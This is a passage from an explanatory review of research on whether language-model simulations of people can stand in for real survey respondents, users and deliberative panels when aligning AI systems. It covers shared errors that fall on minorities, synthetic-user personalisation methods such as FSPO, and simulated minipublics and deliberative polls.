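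Comparing groups removes part of the shared error. In Zerhoudi's data, 65% of this error was the same in every country for a given question and answer, so subtracting one country's figure from another's removes that part. The average error fell modestly, from 19.9 points for a single country's figure to 16.6 for the difference between two. This gain depends on the model making the same mistake about both groups. The mistakes differed in Pew's World Cup question, where the simulated gap between Hispanic and other adults was more than four times the real one.

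### Why models make the same mistakes

One cause is the training that turns a language model into an assistant. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) collected 20 datasets of human answers from more than 130 countries and tested how well 45 models predicted the spread of answers in a group. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 on a scale where 100 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than treating every answer as equally likely. That model dates from early 2025, so its score is weak evidence about today's best systems, but the comparison between models before and after assistant training is still informative.

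Hu and colleagues tested 13 such pairs and sorted the questions by how divided people were. They measured division by entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers split evenly among the options. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, assistant training improved the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people became more divided, and the training made predictions worse above an entropy of about 0.8, which for a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76 to 24. Most questions that an alignment procedure would need to ask the public are probably more divisive than that, since there is little reason to consult people on what nearly everyone accepts.

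Hu and colleagues explain this by what each stage of training penalises. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text by many different authors, which amounts to minimising

Σ p log(p/q)

where p is how often people write something and q is the probability that the model gives it. If people write something fairly often and the model gives it almost no probability, this sum becomes very large, so the model has to leave room for unusual views. Training by reinforcement learning instead amounts to minimising

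Σ q log(q/σ)

where σ is a target distribution that favours highly rated replies. A reply that the model never gives has q = 0 and adds nothing to this sum. The model can do well by concentrating on one popular kind of reply and dropping the rest.

Assistant training seems to help simulation overall. Hu and colleagues estimate that it raised the score by 6.5 points directly, probably because trained models follow the instructions better, and lowered it by 1.7 points by narrowing the answers. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) try to keep the benefit without the narrowing. A model without assistant training writes several candidate replies, and an assistant model picks one without editing it. This combination was the most accurate and varied option in their experiments. But they tested conversation, and a model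 that converses realistically won't necessarily produce a realistic spread of opinions.

Uneven training data is another likely cause. Models learn about people largely from online text, and Pew found especially large errors for people who rarely or never use the internet. In SimBench, scores were 9.9 points lower for groups defined by religious practice than for the general population, compared with 1.2 points lower for groups defined by gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so these drops are probably upper bounds. But a shortage of online text can't explain all the errors. In a test on the 2026 Senate elections, simulated voters were least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, even though many young people are online. Weak ties to a party may matter as much, because they leave the model with less to infer from, and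 its answers may then reflect its default opinions.

The third cause is the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has no training data. Opus 4.6 could not have learned from its training how Republicans would react to a war that began on 28 February 2026. Putting recent news into the prompt might fix some of the error but would not fix most of it, because Pew's twins were off by 12 points on questions Pew had asked in earlier years, regardless of how much opinion had changed since.

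### Better results, with real data to lean on

Real polls also have shared errors. The Senate test comes from Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, which forecast 14 races five weeks before the vote, so the model couldn't have seen the results. The simulated voters overstated the Republican margin by 5.7 points on average, and polls from the same time overstated it by 3.8. The typical miss was 8.3 points for simulated voters and 6.4 for polls. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in polls doing better, but the gap it reports is much smaller than Pew's results might suggest. This may be partly because the researchers had calibrated their simulated electorate to the 2024 results.

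The most favourable results come from systems that start from real answers. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, fine-tuned an open-weight model on more than 12 million published results for groups in about 40 countries. The model receives the national answer to a question and predicts how the answers of a group, such as women over 65, differ from it. On 278 held-out questions, 4.5% of its predicted answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. The figure was 5.1% for a statistical model that used each group's typical difference from the national answer on earlier questions, and 5.6% for assigning every group the national answer.

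That is a real but narrow improvement over a sensible baseline, which few studies in this area include. Almost all the questions came from survey series that the model had seen in training. On surveys conducted after the underlying model's release, assuming that each group's last known gap still held was more accurate than using the model (4.1% error against 4.6%). Imam founded the company that sells the system and hasn't released the model. The input also includes the national answer, so somebody must already have asked the public. The result supports using simulation to break a real survey down by group, but not to replace the survey.

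Another approach changes how much each simulated person counts. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) invent up to 300 personas, have them answer a survey, and choose weights that make their combined answers match the real results on most of the questions. They then apply the same weights to the remaining questions. On a survey about science, the mean squared error was 0.0332 with equal weights and 0.0087 with the fitted weights, so the typical error fell from about 18 points to 9.

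The weights transfer to new questions in the same survey, but Wang and colleagues don't claim that they transfer to other surveys. The method was also less accurate for Hong Kong than for the US or Britain, with the largest errors where Hong Kong's answers differed most from American ones. A more basic limit is that weighting can't produce an answer that no persona gives. Wang and colleagues therefore search for personas that make the answers more varied before they fit the weights. This step would be essential for a panel like Pew's, where so many answers were never chosen.

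Reweighting also breaks the link between simulations and people. Wang and colleagues found that personas generated for the US, once reweighted, matched Hong Kong's answers better on average than personas generated for Hong Kong did. Those US personas are fine for estimating a percentage, but it would be strange to say they represent anyone in Hong Kong.

Zerhoudi's simpler correction takes the average error on each question in seven countries and subtracts it from the estimates for five others, which reduced their average error from 19.4 points to 12.9. The real answers used for such a correction are called a *calibration sample*, and all of these methods need one in some form.

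### What this would do to minorities

In the earlier example, real patients preferred the blunt version by 60 to 40, and after training, the hospital's assistant replied gently in only about 2% of cases. Suppose the hospital instead trains it on feedback from a simulated panel that exaggerates the split to 80 to 20, a smaller distortion than several in Pew's results. With the same formula and settings, the assistant would reply gently in about one case in a million.

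Smaller minorities may not appear in the feedback at all. In Pew's January survey, 11% of Americans said abortion should be illegal in all cases, and not one Opus twin in a hundred agreed. If 11% of patients wanted to hear nothing until a relative was with them, and the simulated panel also left them out, the assistant would have no examples of that preference to learn from.

Relying on the majority view is safer, but only when the majority is large. In the same survey, 60% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases. The figure was 62% among the Opus twins and 48% among the GPT twins, so a rule based on majority opinion would have depended on which company's model the organisers chose.

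Shared errors repeatedly fall on the same people, such as the Republican who dislikes Israel or the Hispanic adult with no interest in football. If errors were independent, everyone would lose on some questions and gain on others. Hu and colleagues warn that replacing participation with simulation could take away marginalised communities' chance to shape decisions directly, even as models improve. In its ethics statement, *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), a study of survey simulation, rules out replacing human surveys in consequential decisions, partly because synthetic answers may distort minority views.

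These distortions are also easy to miss. If a group makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients, a 15-point error about its wishes changes the overall figure by only 1.5 points. To notice the error, the hospital would need real answers from enough patients in that group and would have to know beforehand which groups to check.

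## Can synthetic feedback train a model that suits real users?

A hospital that trains its assistant on a simulated panel's majority view also teaches it the panel's errors. Training for personalisation instead teaches the assistant to predict what each of many simulated users would choose next, given a few of their past choices. The assistant then adapts to a real patient based on a few of her own choices, and none of the simulated users has to resemble her.

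Training on feedback from synthetic people might teach a model to adapt to users. The claim that it can teach the model what a given user wants is much stronger, because the simulation then has to be right about that user. Papers in this area often switch between the two claims, although the evidence for them is very different.

### From simulated annotators to invented users

Training on simulated judgments became popular in 2023 with AlpacaFarm, a system Dubois and colleagues built to let researchers try out training methods cheaply by using language models in place of paid annotators. According to Singh and colleagues, its main attraction was that the simulated feedback was 50 times cheaper than crowdworkers' and agreed well with human judgments.

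Researchers have since moved from imitating a typical annotator to imitating many different users. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion persona records, about one for every person alive, each with fields for 1,290 attributes. Its two main validation studies checked whether models stayed in character and whether the personas drawn from human data were extracted well. A persona could pass both checks and still choose differently from any real person.

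Researchers test personalised systems on real people less often than on synthetic users. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 meeting of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. Eighteen used synthetic users and 17 used language models as judges. Only two ran studies with the people who would use the system.

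### How FSPO builds its users

Singh and colleagues tested their method, few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO), on real people. Their main experiment concerns everyday questions, such as what to do at the weekend or which hobby to take up.

They had a model write 30 personas for each combination of age, gender and location, 1,500 in all. GPT-4o then wrote the questions, some that anyone might ask and others tied to a particular trait, such as an older person's question about retirement.

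Next, the researchers needed replies that different people would disagree about. Ten replies by a small Llama model to the same question were nearly interchangeable, with an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical. So the researchers first asked for different viewpoints on each question (someone could learn to cook from a video, a recipe book or a class), then for a reply based on each viewpoint. When they also used several models to write the replies, similarity fell to 0.71.

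A model then read a persona and two replies, and picked the reply the persona would prefer. It judged each pair twice, with the replies in opposite orders, and the researchers discarded any pair where the order changed the result.

Vague personas also led to inconsistent judgments. If a persona doesn't mention food, the judge might pick vegan cake recipes on one question and a steakhouse on the next. In such cases the model chose a reply at random and added a detail to the persona that would lead to the same choice next time. Repeated judgments of a pair went from about as predictable as a 66–34 split before this step to about as predictable as a 97–3 split after it.

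A model with 3 billion parameters is trained on examples that each contain several choices by one persona, a new question and two replies. It learns to favour the reply that the persona chose. The persona changes from one example to the next, so memorising one persona's preferences doesn't help, and the model does best by inferring the kind of user from the listed choices. In one version, it writes a description of the user before it replies.

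Singh and colleagues took the idea from robotics, where engineers train a robot in many simulated environments with randomly varied properties, hoping the real world will look like one more variation. By this reasoning, variety matters more than realism when inventing users.

Simulated users' tastes can't be entirely random. If every taste were an independent coin flip, you couldn't predict a user's ninth choice from the first eight. Prediction is possible only because some tastes go together, and in synthetic data the judging model mostly determines which ones do. An assistant that learns to adapt from this data therefore also learns assumptions about people, some of which will be wrong. For example, it might learn that people who like short, direct emails also want blunt medical news, whether or not that is true. Park and colleagues found that simulated people's attitudes are linked too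 strongly, so the assistant may also learn to infer too much from a few choices.

### What happened with real users

The table shows how often a judge preferred each system's replies to those of the same small model, unmodified. For synthetic users, the judge was GPT-4o, which was given the user's persona.

| Judge | System | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic users | User's past choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
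| Synthetic users | Trained on everyone's preferences, no past choices | 72.4% |
| Synthetic users | FSPO with one past choice | 65.7% |
| Synthetic users | FSPO with four past choices | 72.1% |
| Synthetic users | FSPO with eight past choices | 82.6% |
| Synthetic users | FSPO, describing the user first | 90.3% |
| Synthetic users | Full persona in the prompt, no training | 90.9% |
| 50 real people | FSPO | 68.2% |

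(The paper's headline figure of 87% for synthetic users is an average that includes two other tasks, writing reviews and pitching explanations at the right level.)

Each of the 50 real people first chose between replies to nine questions, then compared FSPO's replies with the original model's on 11 new questions. FSPO's replies won 68.2% of these 550 comparisons, which is well beyond chance but 14 percentage points lower than with synthetic users.

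Human inconsistency could explain a lot of that drop. If FSPO's replies fit real people's settled tastes as often as they fit synthetic users' (82.6% of the time), but people chose against their settled tastes in 22% of comparisons, people would choose FSPO's replies about 68% of the time (0.826 × 0.78 + 0.174 × 0.22). People this inconsistent would make the same choice again about 66% of the time, which is plausible when both replies are decent and the subject is a weekend trip. The researchers had removed this kind of inconsistency from the synthetic users' choices.

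Singh and colleagues didn't ask anyone the same question twice, so we don't know how much of the drop is noise. The rest would come from real tastes that the invented users lacked, or from assumptions about which tastes go together. The synthetic score may also be too high because GPT-4o helped build the users and then judged the test. In the human test, the researchers matched the competing replies for length, format and number of viewpoints, which removed some easy ways for a reply to win.

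A bigger uncertainty is how much of the 68.2% comes from personalisation. Among synthetic users, training on everyone's preferences together, with no information about the individual, already reached 72.4%, a gain over the original model about two thirds as large as FSPO's. With four past choices or fewer, FSPO did no better than this pooled training. The human study did not include this comparison, so its participants may have liked FSPO's replies partly because they were better for everyone. The study could have settled this by giving FSPO somebody else's nine choices and checking whether people liked the replies less.

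In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used real feedback to compare pooled and individual training. They went back to 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier for the PRISM dataset. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, people rated the model trained on everyone's feedback 4.3 points above the original, and the model that also used their own feedback 5.8 points above the original. So pooled feedback provided about three quarters of the benefit. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already adapt by topic, since different people ask about different things.

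Singh and colleagues found a much larger benefit when they ran FSPO on PRISM, where it predicted 82.8% of people's choices, compared with 61.7% for pooled training. But predicting which of two existing replies someone chose is easier than writing one they will like better two years later. This test also used real people's choices, so it is stronger evidence for FSPO's training method than for training on invented users.

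Synthetic feedback can clearly improve a model for real users. It probably also teaches the model some ability to adapt, but nobody has measured how much.

The evidence also covers only everyday recommendations. Singh and colleagues deliberately left out questions about values, where amplifying a bias could do more harm, so their results don't show that the method would work for delivering a diagnosis.

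### When good synthetic scores don't carry over

A research assistant built by Balepur and colleagues also did better with synthetic users than with real ones. It infers a scientist's interests from their papers and proposes ways to tailor a report. With synthetic users, a model judge preferred the personalised proposals to generic ones more than 91% of the time. Five real users who tried an early version liked both kinds about equally.

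In longer interviews, 21 users were satisfied with 73% of the assistant's outputs. The researchers sorted the complaints and found nine common problems that their automatic measures had missed, such as profiles that overstated a user's expertise. They then gave four language models definitions of each problem and worked examples, and asked them to predict which outputs users had liked. None predicted better than always guessing "satisfied".

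*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) gives a more extreme example, though it concerns engagement on online platforms, not individual taste. A predictor trained on real answers ranked synthetic ones fairly well (a correlation of 0.76). A predictor trained on synthetic answers ranked other synthetic answers almost perfectly (0.95) but was useless for ranking real ones (−0.07).

### Other ways to invent a user

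FSPO's users depend on a language model's ideas about people. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PERSONALLLM*, avoid personas altogether. They take ten existing reward models, which disagree about what makes a good reply, and define each user as a weighted mixture of them:

score for user i = w₁ × (score from model 1) + … + w₁₀ × (score from model 10)

Suppose one reward model gives a blunt reply 2 points and a gentle one 1, while another gives them 0 and 3. A simulated user who weights the models 80–20 prefers the blunt reply, 1.6 to 1.4, while one who weights them equally prefers the gentle reply, 2 to 1. A researcher can create as many simulated users as they want by drawing new weights.

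These mixtures disagree with each other far more than personas do. Zollo and colleagues had 1,000 users of each kind pick the best of eight replies. Most of the personas chose the same reply on about 90% of questions, but most of the mixtures did so on only about half. The researchers offer the mixtures as a hard test for personalisation methods and don't claim that the mixtures behave like real people. That is a reasonable use, but it can't show what any patient wants.

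Castricato and colleagues' census-based personas match the real population's mix of attributes more closely, but GPT-4 had to help fill in the personal characteristics that the census doesn't record.

The AlignX dataset, from *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026), has 1.3 million examples, most of them drawn from text that real people wrote on Reddit. A model rates replies to the same post on 90 dimensions, such as agreeableness. The researchers then pick two contrasting replies and label one of them as preferred. They search Reddit for other posts and replies that show the same leaning, and combine 16 of them into a composite "user".

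After training on the full dataset, Li and colleagues' models identified the preferred reply about 60% of the time from a user's posts or past choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The better model reached 91% from a written description of the user, but a model had written that description by comparing the two replies, so it nearly revealed the answer. The result still shows that the assistant can follow a stated preference. Li and colleagues conclude that inferring what someone wants is the main obstacle, and the results support them.

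In AlignX, Li and colleagues also tested more directly whether adapting is a general skill. They took models trained on the 90 dimensions and trained them a little further on two new ones, humour and practicality. The skill carried over only slightly, as these models reached almost 54% accuracy, compared with 52% for a model without the earlier training.

### Predicting what a given user wants

Predicting a particular person's judgments is harder, and *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 32 trained annotators. The annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, either preferring one or staying neutral. Afterwards they watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud. The researchers then gave a model between one and eight of an annotator's judgments and had it predict others.

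| Information about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgments, clicks and viewing times | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past judgments and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

These are averages over four models, all now dated. The researchers' recommended setup, with eight examples and reasons, reached 58.1% and 55.8%. Part of the improvement came from using the person's own examples, since using another annotator's lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. Reasons helped more than anything else, but they took about five times as long to collect as clicks. It is probably still worth asking a patient why she prefers the gentle version of a test result.

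Still, the predictions were not clearly more accurate than always giving an annotator's own most common label, a rule that would be useless for training because it can't tell a good reply from a bad one. The people who most often disagreed with the group were the hardest to simulate, as were those who often chose neutral on helpfulness. A personalised assistant depends most on information about the individual when that person departs from the majority, and on those judgments the model was right about 36% of the time. Picking one of the three labels at random would get 33% right, and always predicting the majority view would get none.

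Kirk and colleagues found a similar weakness when they had GPT-4o play each of their participants, using the person's demographics and own account of their values. GPT-4o picked the person's favourite of four models 40% of the time when it was shown their real conversations with the models, and 32% of the time when it held the conversations itself. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the participants' own ratings and rankings gave the same favourite 69% of the time.

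The simulated users were much better at ranking the models overall. But the ones who read the real conversations ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, reversing the real result. A developer who relied on them would have concluded that personalisation didn't help. Simulated users also strongly favoured whichever model came first. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last model best 7% of the time.

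More detail about people doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) compared simulations with 29 real tests in which 2,073 people chose between designs for websites, apps and similar products. Over 78 tasks, GPT-4.1 picked the participants' overall favourite 53% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.2 picked it 65% of the time. Guessing between two designs would get 50%. The researchers conclude that the choice of model makes no difference, but 78 tasks are too few to rule out a real improvement. They work for UXtweak, the research platform that supplied the data.

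In their clearest result, GPT-4.1 simulated a group best when one prompt described the whole audience and asked for 20 varied participants at a time. The spread of simulated choices differed detectably from real people's in 44% of tasks. Simulating the participants one by one, each with their own persona, raised that share to 91%, because the simulated individuals agreed with each other far more than real people do. Removing the personal details from the group prompt made almost no difference.

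Stronger models may do better at all of this, although the newer model in Park and colleagues' study was barely better at using personal data. For now, an assistant trained on synthetic users still has to learn from each patient what that patient wants.

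## Can simulated people deliberate or vote in place of real ones?

An assistant can learn how each patient likes to hear bad news, but a hospital has to settle some matters for all patients. It needs a default for patients who have told the assistant nothing. It also needs rules for questions that no patient can decide alone, such as what the assistant should do when relatives ask about a result. The hospital could ask a group of patients to vote on these questions, with or without discussing them first.

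Simulated patients could vote or deliberate in place of real ones. Voting only requires the model to predict preferences that people already have, while deliberation also requires it to predict what they will think after hearing new arguments. A model that correctly predicts someone's current opinion may be bad at predicting how that opinion will change.

Simulating deliberation is attractive because real discussion is hard to scale. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes how broad participation, meaningful discussion and political equality often conflict with one another.

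### Leike's plan for simulated minipublics

*A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023) sets out an early plan for simulating discussion on a large scale. Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time but presented the plan as his own, not the company's. The plan concerns the defaults and limits that apply to all of a chatbot's users, such as what the chatbot says when asked about abortion. Companies mostly choose these on their own, and Leike worries that commercial incentives will decide them.

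His model is the *minipublic*, a small group drawn at random from the population that studies an issue, discusses it and reaches a decision. Leike estimates that a reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an AI system raises millions of detailed questions about values. At $200,000 each, a million minipublics would cost $200 billion. A democratic process could write a chatbot's general principles, but it couldn't rule on every training example. Leike therefore wants real groups to decide a sample of questions and a model to imitate them on the rest:

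1. Collect questions about values that a chatbot already faces, including controversial topics and unclear cases in a company's content rules.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss these questions, with AI assistants to help them find information, and record the discussions. Each person also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views.
3. Fine-tune a language model on the records so that, given one participant's background, it imitates what that participant said and decided.
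4. For each new question, run several copies of the model with different backgrounds, let them discuss it, and combine their conclusions into one answer.

Leike imagines a button beside every chatbot reply that users could press to object. A simulated minipublic would then discuss whether the reply was appropriate, and the user could read the discussion or join in. If the simulated group disagreed with the chatbot, the case could go to a human reviewer and then into the training data.

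The last step doesn't specify how to combine the conclusions. An ordinary vote tends to override minorities who care strongly, so Leike also considers quadratic voting, where casting v votes on a question uses v² credits from a fixed budget. A patient with 16 credits could cast four votes on the one question that matters most to her, or one vote on each of 16 questions. Real voters might trade votes illicitly, but a designer can stop simulated voters from doing so. However, quadratic voting requires the model to predict how strongly people feel as well as what they prefer. In the Pew Research Center's tests, two models made opposite errors about the strength of people's views.

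Leike suggests two checks with real people. Participants could rate how well their imitation represents them, or researchers could put the same question to a real minipublic and a simulated one and compare the decisions. He thinks the second check comes closer to what matters, but it is more expensive. The simulation must also use real people's backgrounds, because invented participants have no real counterparts who can hold the discussion.

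Leike acknowledges that the people in the recorded discussions would influence the results far more than anyone else, and that nobody would be responsible for a bad decision. The model might also rely on stereotypes or represent rare opinions poorly. Better-informed people make better decisions, but education tends to change people's values, so a smarter simulation might no longer represent the person it started from. Leike wants people to stay involved in all important decisions and regards the simulation as a cheap approximation to them.

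He also warned that it was technically hard to make simulated participants learn and change their minds as people do. Later studies have tested this part of the plan most directly.

### What a digital representative has to get right

Leike's simulated participants imitate what people said. Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead judge a digital representative by the value of the resulting decision, not its words. They argue that imitation is too strict a standard, but that it can also be too lenient because small errors in each turn can add up over several rounds of discussion.

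Their measure compares what the decision procedure delivers with the real people and with their representatives:

gap = max over τ and Q of L(E[Q(ω)] with the people, E[Q(ω)] with the representatives)

Here τ is the decision procedure, ω is the outcome, Q is the value of that outcome to each participant, and L measures the gap between the two sets of expected values. A perfect representative has a gap of zero.

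Suppose a patient values a gentle default at 8 and a blunt one at 3. If she took part, her group would choose the gentle default 70% of the time, so her expected value is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5. A clumsy representative that keeps the probability at 70% represents her perfectly by this measure. Another might copy her style exactly but leave out her one persuasive objection. If the group then chose the gentle default only 40% of the time, her expected value would fall by 1.5 to 5.0.

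Jarrett and colleagues prove that exact copies always meet this standard. Other representatives also meet it when part of what people say doesn't affect the value of the outcome. The "max" in the formula makes the standard demanding, because a representative has to work under every procedure and every way of valuing outcomes the designer has in mind. Success with one mediator therefore doesn't show that the representative would serve the patient in an open debate or a vote.

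### The DeepMind experiment

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on records of 1,662 online discussions involving 2,290 people in the UK. Each group of three to five considered a divisive political question, such as whether to tax large fortunes. An AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, then revised it based on their critiques. The participants never saw each other's contributions.

The representatives replaced only people's critiques. The researchers fine-tuned two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 1,332 of the discussions and tested them on the other 330, which involved different people and questions. To write each critique, a model used the draft, the person's real opinion on the same question, and their opinions and critiques on other questions from the same session. Models that received only demographics, or only scores for how much the person agreed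 with other proposals, were much worse at predicting what people wrote.

The mediator then revised its draft using the simulated critiques, and another model estimated how much each person would agree with the result. Estimated agreement fell significantly when the critiques came from models without fine-tuning. It fell little or not at all when they came from fine-tuned models, whether those models replaced one person's critique or the whole group's.

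This is a good result for a narrow task. Each person had already given their opinion on the question, and the mediator had used it to write the draft, so the critique only had to add what the draft had missed. In one of the paper's examples, a participant supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger fine-tuned model repeated this worry, but the smaller one agreed with the draft and praised its nuance. Such a reply does no harm if the draft is already acceptable, so it may score well even if it doesn't represent the participant's views.

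Jarrett and colleagues noticed that the mediator tended to disregard unusual critiques, which also made the test easier. When they replaced one critique per group, a second automatic judge rated the final statements about equally close to the originals, whichever model wrote the replacement. Even the small model without fine-tuning scored only 13 percentage points below the best possible score, compared with 30 points below when it replaced everyone's critiques. A bad simulation of the one patient who objects will look harmless if the procedure ignores her objection, but she would have had little influence in person either.

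Both judges of these outcomes were language models, and the one that estimated agreement came from the same line of research as the mediator. The researchers accept that human endorsement is the firmest test of a representative and that their work lacks it. They intend representatives for simulations that help design better procedures, which real people would then have to test, and they reject using them as substitutes for human accountability in decisions.

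### Choosing by predicted preferences

Other systems use predictions to choose an outcome without simulating a participant's side of the conversation. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) distinguishes projects that represent people by predicting their judgments from projects that help people deliberate. DeepMind's consensus-finding systems do some of both.

In the first of these, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), people write their opinions and a language model drafts several possible consensus statements. A reward model predicts how much each person would agree with each draft, and a formula uses the predictions to rank the drafts. Suppose three patients' predicted agreement is 7, 7 and 1 for one draft and 5, 5 and 4 for another. The first draft has the higher average, 5.0 against 4.7, but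 the second is much better for the least satisfied patient. Even if every prediction is correct, somebody has to choose whether to rank drafts by average agreement or by the agreement of the least satisfied person.

The same people then rated the statements, and preferred the system's to those of a model without this training more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinion written by a group member more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the result, so the statements depended on what each person had written. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a later version with 5,734 participants in 2024, and people preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

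This is a fairly safe way to use predictions because everyone has given an opinion, the predictions only decide which draft people see, and the group can reject a statement that results from a bad prediction. Skipping the final ratings would save little time and remove the only way to discover the mistake.

*Generative social choice*, which Fish, Procaccia and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a mathematical guarantee for minorities. The task is to write a short list of statements that represents a large group, say five statements for 100 patients. A language model predicts how each patient would rate any statement and writes new statements to suit particular sets of patients. The procedure looks for the statement with the highest minimum predicted rating among its 20 strongest supporters. It assigns those 20 patients to the statement, then repeats the search with the rest.

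The procedure guarantees that no 20 patients all rate some missing statement at or above a given level while each rates their own assigned statement below it. Suppose 20 patients did, and the level was 4. When the procedure assigned a statement to the first of them, all 20 were still available, so it could have chosen the missing statement. It would have chosen another only if that statement's 20 supporters, including this first patient, all rated it at least 4, which contradicts the patient's rating below 4. So 20 patients who share a view can't all lose out in this way, even if the other 80 disagree with them.

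The proof assumes that the model predicts ratings correctly and always finds the best statement. If it finds the best statement but each predicted rating may be off by up to ε, the 20 patients could all prefer a missing statement, but not all by more than 2ε. For example, if no prediction is off by more than half a point, they could not all prefer it by more than one point. This limit on errors has to hold for every patient. A low average error isn't enough, because shared errors concentrate on particular groups. If 20 patients want a relative present and the model wrongly predicts that a gently worded report would satisfy them, the procedure will count them as represented.

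Fish and colleagues therefore asked real people whether a list of five statements, built from survey answers about personalised chatbots, represented them. Of 100 participants, 93 felt mostly or perfectly represented. This is encouraging, but a list of five can include statements that contradict each other, so a hospital that needs a single default would still have to choose one.

### Predicting votes

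*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) comes closest to having a model vote. Volunteers compared pairs of policies from a set of 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Comparing every pair would take 2,211 questions, far more than anyone will answer, so the researchers fine-tuned six language models to predict the missing choices.

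On choices held back from training, the models predicted an individual's choices better than a rule that assigns every left-wing voter all of Lula's policies and every right-wing voter all of Bolsonaro's. This shows the models had learned something beyond party loyalty, but the rule is easy to beat. A harder test of whether the models capture individual voters' preferences would be to compare them with a rule that predicts the most popular policy for everyone.

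A random sample of answers combined with the models' predictions gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. This method still needs real answers, and its estimates were compared with the preferences of the study's volunteers, who may not resemble the Brazilian electorate. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) presents the same study with the same six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so current models may well be more accurate on this task.

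A good estimate for the group also doesn't show that an agent would cast any particular person's vote as that person wishes.

### Do simulated people change their minds as real ones do?

Several studies have now compared simulated changes of opinion with real ones. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Leike's proposed test. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. A deliberative poll measures opinion before and after people study and discuss an issue. For each of six models, Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated individuals from real first-round survey records, using age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated individuals read summaries of both sides, then held three rounds of discussion in groups of six.

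The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who took a side.

| Stage | Real panel | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 28.7–89.0% |
| After reading about both sides | 59.3% | 34.0–63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6–49.1% |
| After writing alone instead of discussing | – | 27.9–48.6% |
| After discussion, with each agent told the person's real first answer | – | 43.2–53.8% |

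The real panel supported resuming construction throughout, while all six models' discussions ended with a majority against it. Part of the error came from the models misjudging people's first opinions. But even when the agents started from the real first answers, their final support was 5 to 16 points too low. Assuming that nobody would change sides gives 57.0% support, an error of 2.2 points, so on this question simulating the discussion was less accurate than using the first answers alone.

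It also had little to do with discussion. In the fourth row of the table, each agent saw only its own earlier contributions, yet the results differed from those of the debates by at most 9 points. Jang and colleagues also showed agents an argument against their current view and varied who had supposedly made it. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when the prompt presented the argument as their own earlier statement. Fewer switched when it was attributed to another participant than when no source was given.

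The real panel spent three days with experts and moderators, which no short simulation reproduces. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the models might do better with other settings. Because the Korean committee released individual records only for the first round, the study compares only overall shares. We can't tell how many real participants changed sides in opposite directions, or whether any agent's views changed as those of the person it simulated did.

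These problems are hard to detect from a transcript. In a separate test with invented Korean citizens, Jang and colleagues had other models rate the discussions. Groups in which nobody changed their mind scored at least as well on justification, respect and responsiveness as groups whose opinions shifted a lot. Even before the discussions, the invented citizens' answers differed from real survey results by 29 points on average, and they matched the direction of differences between demographic groups in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

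In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 US voters deliberated on national policy. They gave five models each person's demographics and balanced briefings, but the main test included no discussion. The table shows how hostility towards the other party changed on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Participants | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real people | −0.21 |
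| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

A forecast of no change would again have been more accurate than every model, though only narrowly in DeepSeek's case. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the real voters also met each other and questioned experts. But in one control, the simulated voters read articles on pasta, gardening and chess instead of the policy briefings, and hostility still fell by 0.75 with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Articles on those topics shouldn't reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans, so at least some of the change seems to come from extra text in the prompt, whatever it contains.

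### Following particular people through a discussion

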